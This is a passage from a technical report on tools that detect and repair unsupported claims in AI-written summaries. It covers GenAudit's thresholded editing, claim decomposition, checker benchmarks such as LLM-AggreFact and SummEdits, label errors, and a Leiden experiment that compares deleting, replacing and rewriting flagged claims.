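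The same annotations put GPT-4 and FAVA at a disadvantage, because nobody reviewed their edits. Any error GPT-4 found that Flan-UL2 and both annotators had missed counted as a false alarm. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, looked at 101 summaries that GPT-4 had judged unfaithful but that an older dataset labelled as faithful. In 80 of them, GPT-4 had pointed to a real error that the original annotators had missed.

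GPT-4's true precision on the GenAudit summaries was therefore probably higher than 28.5%, but it was unlikely to have been close to Flan-UL2's. The count of 880 added words doesn't depend on any annotator. On the Wikipedia test, where people made the labels without seeing either model's edits, Flan-UL2's precision was also much higher, at 87% compared with GPT-4's 64%.

### A test with independent labels

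SummEdits, the benchmark that Laban and colleagues built after finding many wrong labels in older datasets, provides a check without this anchoring. They took summaries that an annotator had confirmed to be faithful and used GPT-3.5-turbo to make many small edits to each, some harmless and some not. The same annotator, who by then knew the document well, labelled each edited version as consistent with the source, inconsistent or borderline. After dropping the borderline cases, about 6% of the total, they had 6,348 summaries in ten fields, from Shakespeare scenes to US bills. Annotators agreed on the remaining labels with a kappa of 92.

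About 63% of these summaries are unfaithful, so a program that rejected everything would be right 63% of the time. Laban and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful summaries a program catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. A program that rejected everything would score 50% on this measure.

Krishna and colleagues turned GenAudit into a yes-or-no checker by rejecting every summary in which it suggested an edit. It scored 74.75, compared with 82.06 for GPT-4, 75.49 for Gemini-pro, 74.36 for Claude 2.1 and 57.78 for Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. People scored an estimated 90.92.

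GPT-4 clearly beat GenAudit on SummEdits, even though it raised 50 times as many false alarms in the human evaluation. On SummEdits, it only had to decide whether a summary was faithful, not correct it, and it was evidently much better at noticing that something was wrong than at changing only the wrong words. The fairer labels may also have helped it. In 2023, someone who wanted to know which summaries to read carefully would have done better with GPT-4, while someone who wanted edits to accept or reject would have preferred GenAudit.

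SummEdits scores are hard to translate into everyday use. One checker with a balanced accuracy of 75% might catch 75% of unfaithful summaries and pass 75% of faithful ones, while another with the same score might catch 55% and pass 95%. The second seems more like GenAudit, though Krishna and colleagues don't give the split. If 10 of 100 summaries were unfaithful, the first checker would reject 30, about 8 of them rightly, and the second would reject 10, 5 or 6 of them rightly. The first would therefore give a reviewer three times as much work. The errors in SummEdits are also artificial. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them, which Laban and colleagues say may favour similar models.

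### Making GenAudit flag more

Someone checking a patient's notes might be willing to read through a few hundred false alarms to catch more errors, so Krishna and colleagues added a setting that makes GenAudit flag more. The model writes its corrected sentence one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and normally choosing the most probable one. When the chosen token has a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.99, there was a serious alternative. Their algorithm, thresholded editing, finds these low-probability choices and tries the alternative instead.

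Suppose a source reports that a council voted on Monday to approve a new library, and the summary reads: "The council unanimously approved the new library on Monday." The source doesn't mention a unanimous vote. With invented probabilities, and whole words in place of tokens, the algorithm would work like this:

1. GenAudit writes its usual revision. It copies the sentence unchanged and so misses the error, but it gave "unanimously" a probability of only 0.62. The runner-up was "approved", at 0.35.
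2. The algorithm reads the revision from the left and stops at the first word whose probability is at or below the threshold, written $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.7$, it stops at "unanimously".
3. It puts the runner-up, "approved", in that position.
4. The model finishes the sentence from there: "The council approved plans for the new library on Monday." Without this step, the sentence would read "The council approved approved the new library".
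5. The algorithm compares the two versions and keeps only the change at the point where it stopped, which is the deletion of "unanimously". It discards "plans for", a change further along that nobody asked for.
6. It carries on from the next word of "The council approved the new library on Monday" and repeats the process until it reaches the end.

A threshold of 0 leaves GenAudit's edits unchanged, and a higher one produces more edits. In principle, the algorithm could also undo a good edit. If the model deleted a word but wasn't sure about the deletion, the next most likely word may well be the deleted one, and the algorithm would put it back. The algorithm also takes more time, because the model has to finish the sentence again at each place the algorithm stops.

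Krishna and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 0.99 on the summaries from the human evaluation. Recall rose from about 40% to 60%, while precision fell from 95% to 40%. For 10,000 words with 397 errors, the two ends of that range compare like this:

| | Usual setting | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words caught | 160 | 238 |
| Wrong words missed | 237 | 159 |
| False alarms | 8 | 357 |

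At the high threshold, GenAudit catches 78 more wrong words but also flags 349 more correct ones, so fewer than one in five of the extra flags is right. Accepting every edit at that setting would be a bad idea because it would change about three correct words for every two wrong ones. The setting may be worth using if a person reviews each edit. The reviewer has to look at about 6% of the words instead of 1.7%, but the share of words that stay wrong falls from 2.4% to 1.6%, provided that the reviewer judges every flag correctly.

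Is 40% precision good for that level of recall? Krishna and colleagues compare it with the crudest way to catch more errors, which is to keep the existing flags and add more words at random. Let $\gamma$ be the base rate, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the original recall and precision, and $\alpha'$ the recall one wants. The expected precision is then

$$\beta' = \frac{\alpha'\gamma}{\dfrac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta} + \dfrac{\alpha'-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(1-\dfrac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}\right)}$$

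The numerator is the share of all words that are both wrong and flagged. The denominator is the share of all words that are flagged. It is the sum of the share flagged originally, $\alpha\gamma/\beta$, and the additional share that has to be flagged at random.

They report that precision drops to around 28% when random flags raise recall to just 43%. The formula agrees. With $\gamma = 0.0397$, $\alpha = 0.4037$ and $\beta = 0.9504$, the original flags cover 1.69% of words. Reaching a recall of 0.43 takes another 4.34%, so

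$$\beta' = \frac{0.43 \times 0.0397}{0.0169 + 0.0434} \approx 0.28$$

In the 10,000-word example, catching 10 more errors by flagging words at random would mean flagging 434 extra words, because only 2.4% of the unflagged words are wrong. At the 60% recall that thresholded editing reached, random flagging would have a precision of 7%.

Thresholded editing beat random flagging, which is easy to do. It also beat a more sensible baseline that Krishna and colleagues tried, which flags every word the model wrote with low confidence and skips the rewriting. Letting the model finish the sentence therefore seems to help separate real errors from ordinary uncertainty about wording.

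The algorithm may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. The annotators had seen only GenAudit's usual edits, so an error that both they and the usual setting missed counts as a false alarm if the higher threshold flags it. Krishna and colleagues don't say which threshold gives a recall of 60%, and the right value would probably differ between news and Reddit posts. Anyone who uses this setting therefore has to find a suitable threshold on their own documents.

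## Finding evidence for a claim and judging whether it is supported

GenAudit uses a single model to find the evidence, judge the claim and edit it in one pass. Many other tools do these jobs separately. One program splits the summary into claims, another looks for evidence in the source document, and a checker compares the claims with that evidence. Developers can improve each part on its own, but a mistake in an early step usually causes errors in later ones.

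### Whole sentences or single facts

A verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which part of it is wrong, so some tools first split each sentence into atomic claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal, indivisible fact about one individual or about the relationship between individuals. A person should be able to check it without the surrounding text.

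Splitters differ a lot in how finely they divide a text into claims. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The sentence could count as one claim or as three (the medal, the event and the year). One splitter produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9. A biography with two wrong facts would have an unsupported claim rate of about 10% with the first splitter and 6% with the second, so rates from different splitters aren't comparable.

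A claim can also become ambiguous when a program extracts it from a summary. Suppose a summary reads: "The finance minister clashed with the prime minister over the budget. He resigned in May." According to the source, the finance minister resigned in March and the prime minister in May. A checker that receives only "He resigned in May" can match it to the prime minister and miss the error. With a different source, it might flag a correct claim because it can't determine who "he" refers to.

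Putting the context back gives "The finance minister, who had clashed with the prime minister over the budget, resigned in May," but this version contains two facts again, so a flag on it could refer to either. *DnDScore* (2024) describes this problem and addresses it by giving the checker both versions, the short one as the claim to verify and the long one as context. This changed some verdicts. GenAudit does something similar by including the earlier sentences of the summary.

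Splitting can also lose the link between two facts. If "The minister resigned because the budget failed" is split into "the minister resigned" and "the budget failed", both claims can be true, but the causal link goes unchecked. The splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore selects the checkable content, restores missing context, and identifies the relationships before it splits. It can also decline to split a sentence that contains nothing to verify or makes no sense out of context. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter without that option may extract examples and hypotheticals, which then count as errors.

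But splitting claims into separate facts often fails to improve the verdicts. Tang, Laban and Durrett tested it in *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a widely used small checker of the same name. They split each claim into its facts, typically two to four, and accepted the claim only if every fact passed. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and small checkers got better on some datasets and worse on others, while time and cost rose by a factor of two to four. Requiring every fact to pass also makes a checker more likely to reject supported claims. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, independently of each other, it will reject $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, of supported claims that contain four facts.

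Whole summaries are longer, and there Tamber and colleagues found that the effect depended on the checker. These are averages over four datasets, in balanced accuracy:

| Checker | Whole summary at once (%) | Claim by claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 355 million weights | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| HHEM, open version | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion weights | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| o3-mini | 76.2 | 72.1 |
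| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 73.0 |

Splitting helped the smallest checkers and hurt the larger ones, although the prompts for the two OpenAI models also differed between the two settings. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. With a strong checker, it seems sensible to check one sentence at a time and supply the neighbouring sentences as context.

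### The whole source or selected passages

A checker can compare each claim with the entire source document or with only the passages that a search program retrieves. Retrieval takes less computation and makes very long documents manageable, but it adds two kinds of error.

If the search misses the passage that supports a claim, the checker wrongly flags the claim as unsupported. If it misses a passage that contradicts or qualifies the claim, the checker may fail to catch an error. For example, an annual report might give sales growth as 10% on page 2 and correct it to 6% on page 40. A search for "sales grew 10%" will probably return page 2, which appears to support the claim.

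A search is more likely to miss some of the evidence when a claim draws on several passages. If it finds each necessary passage 90% of the time, independently, it will find all four passages for a claim only 66% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because related sentences are often close together, but more than a quarter of the summary sentences in GenAudit's training data rest on four or more source sentences.

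Some checkers have this problem even when they read the entire source, because they compare the claim with one piece of it at a time. In *GraphCheck*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that such checkers often miss errors that depend on a chain of facts across a long document, and that they need many model calls. Their own method turns the text into a knowledge graph, a network of people and things joined by their relationships, and gives it to a language model along with the text, so that the model can check everything in one call. On seven general and medical benchmarks, the method improved on their baseline models by up to 7.1%.

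Long sources remain difficult even for checkers that read the whole source at once. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested two commercial checkers of this kind. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 80% on sources under 200 words and less than 75% on sources of 800 words or more. The short and long sources came from somewhat different mixes of datasets, so length may not explain the whole drop. But 800 words is only the length of a long news story, and accuracy could well be lower on a 50-page contract.

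Having a checker write out its evidence seems to make its judgments more accurate. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list the evidence for each sentence, name the type of error, explain it and correct it. Leaving the evidence out of the training lowered accuracy on the paper's own test from 91% to 70%.

When a source fits within the model's limit, sending all of it is safer. Retrieval makes more sense for very long documents, but a reviewer who uses it should treat "no evidence found" as a reason to search the document by hand.

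### How checkers reach a verdict

The oldest kind still in use is the entailment classifier. Developers train it on pairs of sentences that people have labelled according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a new pair, it outputs a probability that the first implies the second. SummaC, a system from 2022, extends this to whole documents. If $e(d_i, s_j)$ is the probability that source sentence $d_i$ implies summary sentence $s_j$, its basic version gives a summary of $n$ sentences the score

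$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \, e(d_i, s_j)$$

So each summary sentence is scored only on its best match in the source. A sentence that combines information from two source sentences gets a low score even if it is supported, because neither source sentence implies it alone. AlignScore, a successor, reduces this problem by comparing each summary sentence with longer chunks of the source. These classifiers are small by current standards, with a few hundred million weights.

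MiniCheck is a second kind of checker, a small model trained on synthetic claims. Human-labelled errors are scarce, so its developers had GPT-4 write realistic ones. The company Bespoke Labs later made a 7-billion-parameter version. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version was trained on 14,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset and 21,000 generated by a large Llama model.

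Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *FISCAL*, spell out how a checker of this type can compute its verdict. The model reads the document $D$ and the claim $c$ and is about to write either "yes" or "no". The program takes the probability it gives to "yes",

$$C = P(\text{yes} \mid c, D)$$

and accepts the claim if $C$ is above a threshold. A user who wants to catch more errors can simply raise the threshold, with none of the rewriting that GenAudit's method requires.

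Writing a single token is also fast. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports about 200 milliseconds per check on one graphics card. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, written in 2024 by the people who run LLM-AggreFact, the main benchmark for such checkers, puts the cost of a full benchmark run at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on one's own hardware.

A small checker may need retraining for a new subject. Sharma and colleagues retrained MiniCheck on about 14,000 synthetic examples about financial figures. To make the examples, they paraphrased claims and altered documents by changing numbers, moving a figure to another year or deleting the supporting passage. On their own test data, F1 rose from 67 to 86, close to GPT-4o's 90. On FinDVer, a dataset they hadn't generated, precision was 89% but recall only 58%. They seem to count "supported" as the positive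 answer, the reverse of the usage elsewhere in this report. If so, the retrained checker rejected 42% of the supported claims, and a reviewer would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

InFi-Checker, the model that Bai and colleagues trained, writes a full report instead of a single word. Its training data includes subtle errors, such as turning "the company forecast growth" into "the company grew". On the researchers' own test it got 92% right, compared with 65% for the best prompted model, GPT-4o, but the errors in that test were made the same way as those in the training data. On FRANK, a dataset of human-labelled errors, InFi-Checker scored 77.2%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 (77.1%) and GPT-5 (76.5%). Writing the longer output takes time. Each check took between 34 and 38 seconds and cost a little under one cent, compared with about 50 seconds and almost five cents for GPT-5.

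Word-level detectors mark the unsupported words in a summary instead of judging each sentence as a whole. GenAudit and FAVA do this by editing the text. A purpose-built detector takes the source and summary together as input, estimates the probability that each summary token is unsupported, and joins neighbouring tokens above a threshold into one marked phrase. This takes a single pass and shows a reviewer which phrases to check.

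Some errors have no clear location. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, give the example of a source in which police investigate Philips over its sales on Amazon and let it continue. In the summary, Amazon makes "a record number of sales" and is "ordered by the police to cease operations". The source doesn't mention a record, so a detector might mark "record", "record number" or the whole phrase. Marking the phrase about the police leaves it unclear whether the error is the order itself, who gave it or what it required. Scoring detectors by word overlap will favor some of these choices over others for no good reason.

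Large language models can check claims without special training. The user gives the model the source, the claim and an instruction, and the model answers either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning helps with harder versions of the task, as the results of Peisakhovsky and colleagues show below. It may make no difference for a small trained checker that only has to say yes or no. Seo and colleagues trained one to answer with or without reasoning, and it scored 83.8 in both cases. A person can still read the reasoning and spot a mistake in it.

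Finally, a panel combines the answers of several models. GauntletScore, the commercial system that Hobbs and Hinson sell, breaks a claim into parts and puts closed questions about each part to two fast models from different companies. Unless both rate the claim as supported with high confidence, it also queries a third model, a general-purpose frontier model. The program starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies them by a factor for each answer, with a cap on how much one answer can count. For example, hypothetical factors of 4 and 3 would raise the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. The program counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree.

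Panels of models cost more than a single small model, and they don't always beat their best member. When Tamber and colleagues had four models vote on whether summaries were faithful, the panel scored 80.2%, while one of its members, o3-mini, scored 84.0% alone. Panels of small models can still be good value. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a 2026 panel of ten small open models that scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model at 1/64 of the price.

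### LLM-AggreFact in late 2026

The LLM-AggreFact benchmark combines 11 datasets of human-labelled claims about news summaries, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia passages and chatbot answers. Each example has a document, a claim and a label of "supported" or "unsupported". The test set has 29,320 claims. A checker's score is its average balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371.

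These were the highest averages on the leaderboard on 15 November 2026, along with GauntletScore's result by the same method. The last column shows the averages recalculated without AggreFact-CNN, the dataset of news summaries.

| Checker | Average (%) | News summaries (%) | Average without them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
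| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0 | 67.3 | 80.2 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7 | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7 | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5 | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs) | 77.8 | 67.8 | 78.8 |

All but GauntletScore are decision models, a type that several companies released in 2026. They answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text.

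The ranking means little because the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average, 78.5 to 80.5, includes most of the other systems' averages. Its lead also comes entirely from the news summaries, and without them it would rank sixth of the seven. Hobbs and Hinson took unusual care over the test. They froze the system beforehand, ran every claim once and published the predictions, so anyone can recompute the score. But they keep the code and the names of the underlying models secret, so nobody else can rerun the test.

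They also asked their third model, the general-purpose one, a single question about each of 2,992 claims. On its own, it was 79.6% accurate, compared with 80.0% for the full panel, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The panel does provide a record of how it reached each verdict, and it raises somewhat fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

Progress has been slow, too. The 7-billion-weight MiniCheck led in 2024 with 77.4%, only two points below the current best.

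For a user, the average hides the more important question of which mistakes a checker makes. Over the 11 datasets, GauntletScore accepted 82% of the supported claims and caught 77% of the unsupported ones. One of its fast models, used alone, accepted 89% and caught 67%. In 1,000 claims of which 50 are unsupported, this would mean:

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
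| GauntletScore | 39 | 11 | 172 |
| Fast model alone | 33 | 17 | 104 |

More than three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms in either case. Results may be better on a real workload, because some of the 11 datasets are harder than ordinary summaries and some of their labels are wrong. Still, a checker near the top of this leaderboard isn't accurate enough to delete claims without review.

### Why scores on the news summaries vary so much

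Only 57 of the 558 claims in the news portion are unsupported. Balanced accuracy gives those 57 half the total weight, so each one changes the score by almost 0.9 points. GauntletScore caught 33 of them and the fast model caught 21, and that difference of 12 accounts for most of the nine-point gap between their scores. GauntletScore's 95% interval on this dataset runs from 70 to 83.

Each "claim" is a summary of several sentences, usually correct except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two people swapped. A checker that judges the whole summary at once tends to approve it despite the error. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 news summaries that the fast model got wrong, eight of them because it checked the summary one sentence at a time. This is probably the best argument for checking sentences separately.

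Wrong labels may be the biggest problem. Seo and colleagues took 94 claims from the same news dataset, half of them labelled unsupported, and reviewed the doubtful ones. They ended up with 62 supported, 21 unsupported and 12 ambiguous claims (the published counts add up to 95), so the number labelled unsupported fell by more than half. If the 57 test claims were mislabelled at the same rate, a perfect checker would flag fewer than half of them as unsupported and score only about 72%. The leading decision models, at 64% to 68%, would then be close to the best score a correct checker could get, and a score of 76% would partly reflect agreement with wrong labels.

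That is speculative, because Seo and colleagues filtered their claims first and warn against applying their error rate to the full datasets. Hobbs and Hinson say most of the extra errors GauntletScore caught were real, but AI agents made that assessment and no person checked it.

### How wrong labels changed the rankings

*Verifying the Verifiers* covers much more than news. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, the 11 in LLM-AggreFact and three others. They first removed claims that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it's impossible to tell what "this" refers to.

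The researchers didn't have the resources to recheck every label, so they had four language models judge the claims and flagged those where at least one model disagreed with the label. They then used three more prompts to screen the models' reasoning for gaps and bad logic, which left 344 cases. Two researchers read each case, spending about four minutes on it. The model was wrong in only 68 cases, the label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous. Wrong and ambiguous labels together made up about 16% of the collection.

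In a typical ambiguous case, a football report mentions "United" and a claim refers to the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. The report supports the claim only if the checker may use knowledge of the nickname.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the nine models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck's score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but it dropped from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and moved from third to second, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the ambiguous cases alone, scored against their original labels, MiniCheck came first with 30.9, and o1 got 9.4, less than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. MiniCheck's earlier advantage over o1 thus came from the ambiguous cases.

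This cleaning could favour large language models. Reviewers checked a label only if such a model had contradicted it, and they read the model's reasoning before deciding, which risks the same anchoring as in GenAudit's human evaluation. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used in the cleaning from the ranking, but o1 is closely related to two of them. MiniCheck's fall of three places may therefore be somewhat exaggerated.

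### Do small trained checkers still beat prompted models?

Seo and colleagues then added nine worked examples to the prompts, which improved the scores of all but one of the 12 language models. GPT-4o's score rose from 83.3 to 87.3. o1's rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result overall and well above MiniCheck's 81.2. Other sets of examples worked about equally well.

The examples probably help by showing the model how strict to be in cases that depend on convention. Without them, o1 accepted more than 80% of the ambiguous claims in every category with more than a handful of cases. With them, it accepted less than about 60% in each of those categories, except where the ambiguity was about numbers.

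MiniCheck did about as well as o1 on simpler claims but worse on two datasets where a checker has to combine several facts. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, MiniCheck scored about 60 and o1 at least 75. On Hover, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, MiniCheck scored about 75 and o1 about 85.

Better training data closed part of the gap. Seo and colleagues generated chains of linked facts from Wikipedia, such as one linking "computers execute programs" to a definition of a program, and wrote claims that could be verified only with the whole chain. To create unsupported claims, they removed some of the documents or changed a detail. A model with 8 billion weights scored 66 on CoverBench when trained partly on this data, and 58.5 without it.

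Later results revise the 2024 finding by Krishna and colleagues that small trained models beat prompted ones. Their result was mixed even then, because GPT-4 flagged far too many correct words but was better than GenAudit at deciding whether a summary contained an error. By 2025, a strong general model given a few examples was clearly better at this than the small trained checkers. In late 2026, specialised decision models again perform as well as general ones, but the best of those with a published size have 27 billion weights, almost four times as many as MiniCheck.

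The small checkers' remaining advantages are speed, price and privacy, because they can run on the user's own computer. Seo and colleagues tested only verdicts, so their results don't show whether prompted models can now also make small edits, which was GPT-4's main weakness in the GenAudit tests.

### A judge that has seen the human labels

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed at Vectara, extends the use of worked examples. Before the language model judges a summary, FaithJudge gives it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors, with the relevant parts of the source.

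FaithJudge was tested on FaithBench, a set of 75 deliberately difficult articles with ten summaries each. The judge model saw nine labelled summaries of an article and assessed the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%. Without the labelled summaries, the same model scored at most 68.8%. The open version of HHEM scored 52.6%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. The labels did not help one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed at about 61%.

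FaithJudge can catch subtle errors. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, an article about an explosion at a chemical plant calls the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic". Grok-3's summary called it carcinogenic, and FaithJudge flagged the change.

FaithJudge's ranking of the ten summarising models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than Vectara's original leaderboard was. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the annotators, compared with 16 for the leaderboard.

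The method requires people to label several summaries of each article first, so it suits a benchmark that reuses the same articles but can't help with a new document. Some of its success may also come from different models making the same mistake about the same article, in which case the judge only has to recognise an error that people have already marked.

### Finding each error in a summary

An editor needs to know what is wrong with a summary, which a single verdict on the whole summary doesn't show. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested how well large models could list every error in a summary, with a short, plain description of each. They started from an existing dataset in which people had explained the errors in summaries, and found that it missed many errors. They then had a language model suggest more errors and people decide which were real. This raised the number of known errors by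 31% and found at least one error in 128 of 500 summaries that had been thought to be faithful. The final benchmark has 1,405 summaries. GPT-4o compares each model's list of errors with the human one, and people who checked its matching found few mistakes.

The best of four models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.67. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models would presumably do better, but the comparison between methods is still useful. Averaged over the four models, F1 was:

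- 0.46 with a plain instruction
- 0.54 with worked examples
- 0.55 when the model first split the summary into atomic claims and checked each one
- 0.60 when the model reasoned freely before answering

Asking the model first whether the summary contained any errors worsened the results, because it tended to answer no. Even for a yes-or-no verdict, asking for a complete list of errors and rejecting the summary if any were listed worked better. This catches more bad summaries but also causes more false alarms.

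The errors missed most often were details added to the summary that are true but absent from the source, such as the name of the asteroid that a Japanese spacecraft landed on. To find out why, Peisakhovsky and colleagues took the true additions that GPT-4o had missed and replaced them with similar false ones, for instance by swapping one British city for another. GPT-4o then caught 88% of them, so it had evidently been checking the summary against information from its training as well as against the source.

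In many of the false alarms, the models flagged facts that follow from the source but don't appear in it word for word. In others, they flagged omissions, even though they were instructed to check only what the summary included.

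## Deleting, replacing or rewriting an unsupported claim

After a checker flags a claim, an editor can delete it, replace it with text from the source, rewrite it, or write the whole passage again. Suppose a summary of a news story reads, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source mentions the 15 years but not the date of the arrest.

- Deleting the claim removes the date, but also the prison term, which was correct. Deletion can't add a false statement, though it can leave gaps, such as a "he" with nobody to refer to.
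- Replacing the claim with a sentence from the source gives "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." The new text is certain to be in the source, but it may read awkwardly or be about something else.
- Rewriting the claim gives "She could face 15 years in prison." This usually keeps the most, but a language model writes the new text and can make a new mistake.
- Regenerating means having a model summarise the source again from the beginning. The new summary may lose things the old one got right, and somebody has to check all of it.

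GenAudit rewrites each sentence but shows the result as small deletions and replacements, so it would probably keep the prison term too.

### The Leiden experiment

The arrest claim comes from an August 2026 experiment at Leiden University, reported in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026). The experiment compared deletion, replacement and rewriting on the same claims. It used RAGTruth, a set of AI-written texts in which people have marked the unsupported phrases. The texts include summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions written from structured data.

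The experiment had five steps:

1. A detector, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, read 2,700 answers and flagged 916 as containing something unsupported. According to the human annotations, 740 of them did and 176 did not. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers.
2. A rule-based program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims.
3. A checker, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, compared each claim with the full source. Its score was the probability it gave to "yes, supported", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair.
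4. The program made three repaired versions of every answer, one for each kind of edit.
5. Three LLM judges read the original and the repaired versions beside the source and marked any unsupported text. An answer with even one mark counted as unfaithful.

The deletion version dropped all 3,014 claims. The replacement version replaced each claim with the source fragment that shared the most words with it, or dropped the claim if that fragment failed a check. In the rewriting version, a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, wrote a new claim. If the new claim failed the check, the program tried a source fragment, and if that failed too, it dropped the claim.

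A program checks new text for numbers, dates and names that do not appear in the source, and the checker then scores the edited text again. The model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and only 913 passed. Source fragments replaced another 459 claims, and the "rewriting" version deleted the remaining 1,642, more than half of all flagged claims.

These are the results for the 916 answers. Retention is the share of the original text left after editing, measured here by length. The last three rows give the percentage of answers that each judge found unfaithful.

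| | Unedited | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims deleted | 0 | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Text retained (%) | 100 | 64.3 | about 75 | 80.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B (main judge) | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

Deletion reduced the share of unfaithful answers by 39.2 percentage points, as scored by the main judge, and rewriting reduced it by 28.4 percentage points. Deletion removed the most errors and also the most text.

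Some of the retained text was worthless. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements", and the checker gave the claim a score of 0.01. The replacement version used a source sentence that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming" instead. This sentence passed the check because the source supports it, but the check doesn't test whether the new text is about the same thing as the old. The menu sentence also counts as saved text in the retention figure. The rewriting model did better here by dropping the mention of upscale and trendy elements.

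Deletion would also have removed less information if the program had split the arrest claim into its two facts. It could then have dropped the date and kept the prison term.

### Why clean answers were edited too

The program edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which the annotators had marked no errors. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of the edited answers. Across all 176 answers, deletion removed about a quarter of the text, while rewriting removed a tenth.

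The reason is the checker's low precision. Of the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human annotations, 1,206 overlapped a phrase the annotators had marked as unsupported. The checker caught 1,035 of these, a recall of 86%. But it also flagged 1,549 other claims, so its precision was only 40%.

That means it wrongly flagged about 27% of the supported claims. The average answer has between eight and nine claims, so if false alarms were independent, about 93% of answers with no unsupported claims would contain at least one false alarm. The actual figure is a little lower, perhaps because false alarms cluster in certain answers.

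A stricter threshold would seem the obvious remedy, but it helped very little:

| Repair if the score is below | Claims flagged | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 | 46 | 79 |
| 0.50 (used) | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 40 | 86 |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 33 | 91 |

Even at a threshold of 0.10, more than half of the flags are false alarms. Of the 1,549 supported claims that the checker flagged at the usual setting, 1,098 scored below 0.10. Most of these false alarms therefore came from confident scores that were wrong by the annotators' standard, which no threshold can fix.

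The 83.5% does need some context. These 176 answers are the ones that had already fooled the detector in the first step, which correctly left 1,581 other clean answers alone. Over the whole test set, then, the system edited about 147 of 1,757 clean answers, or 8%. Running a separate detector on the whole answer first prevented a lot of needless editing, at the price of 203 faulty answers that nobody repaired. (This detector was also the best of five training runs, so another run might well have done worse.)

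Some of the edits to clean answers may have been right, if the annotators overlooked errors. The main judge found something unsupported in 74% of the 176 answers before any repair, although the judges also have problems.

### Three judges who disagree

The judges ranked the three edits in the same order but otherwise agreed little. Deletion lowered the share of unfaithful answers by 39.2 points according to Qwen, 26.1 according to Llama and 4.3 according to Gemma. Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Their agreement with the human annotations of the unedited answers was also poor, at 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. Gemma labelled nearly every answer unfaithful, so editing barely lowered its figures.

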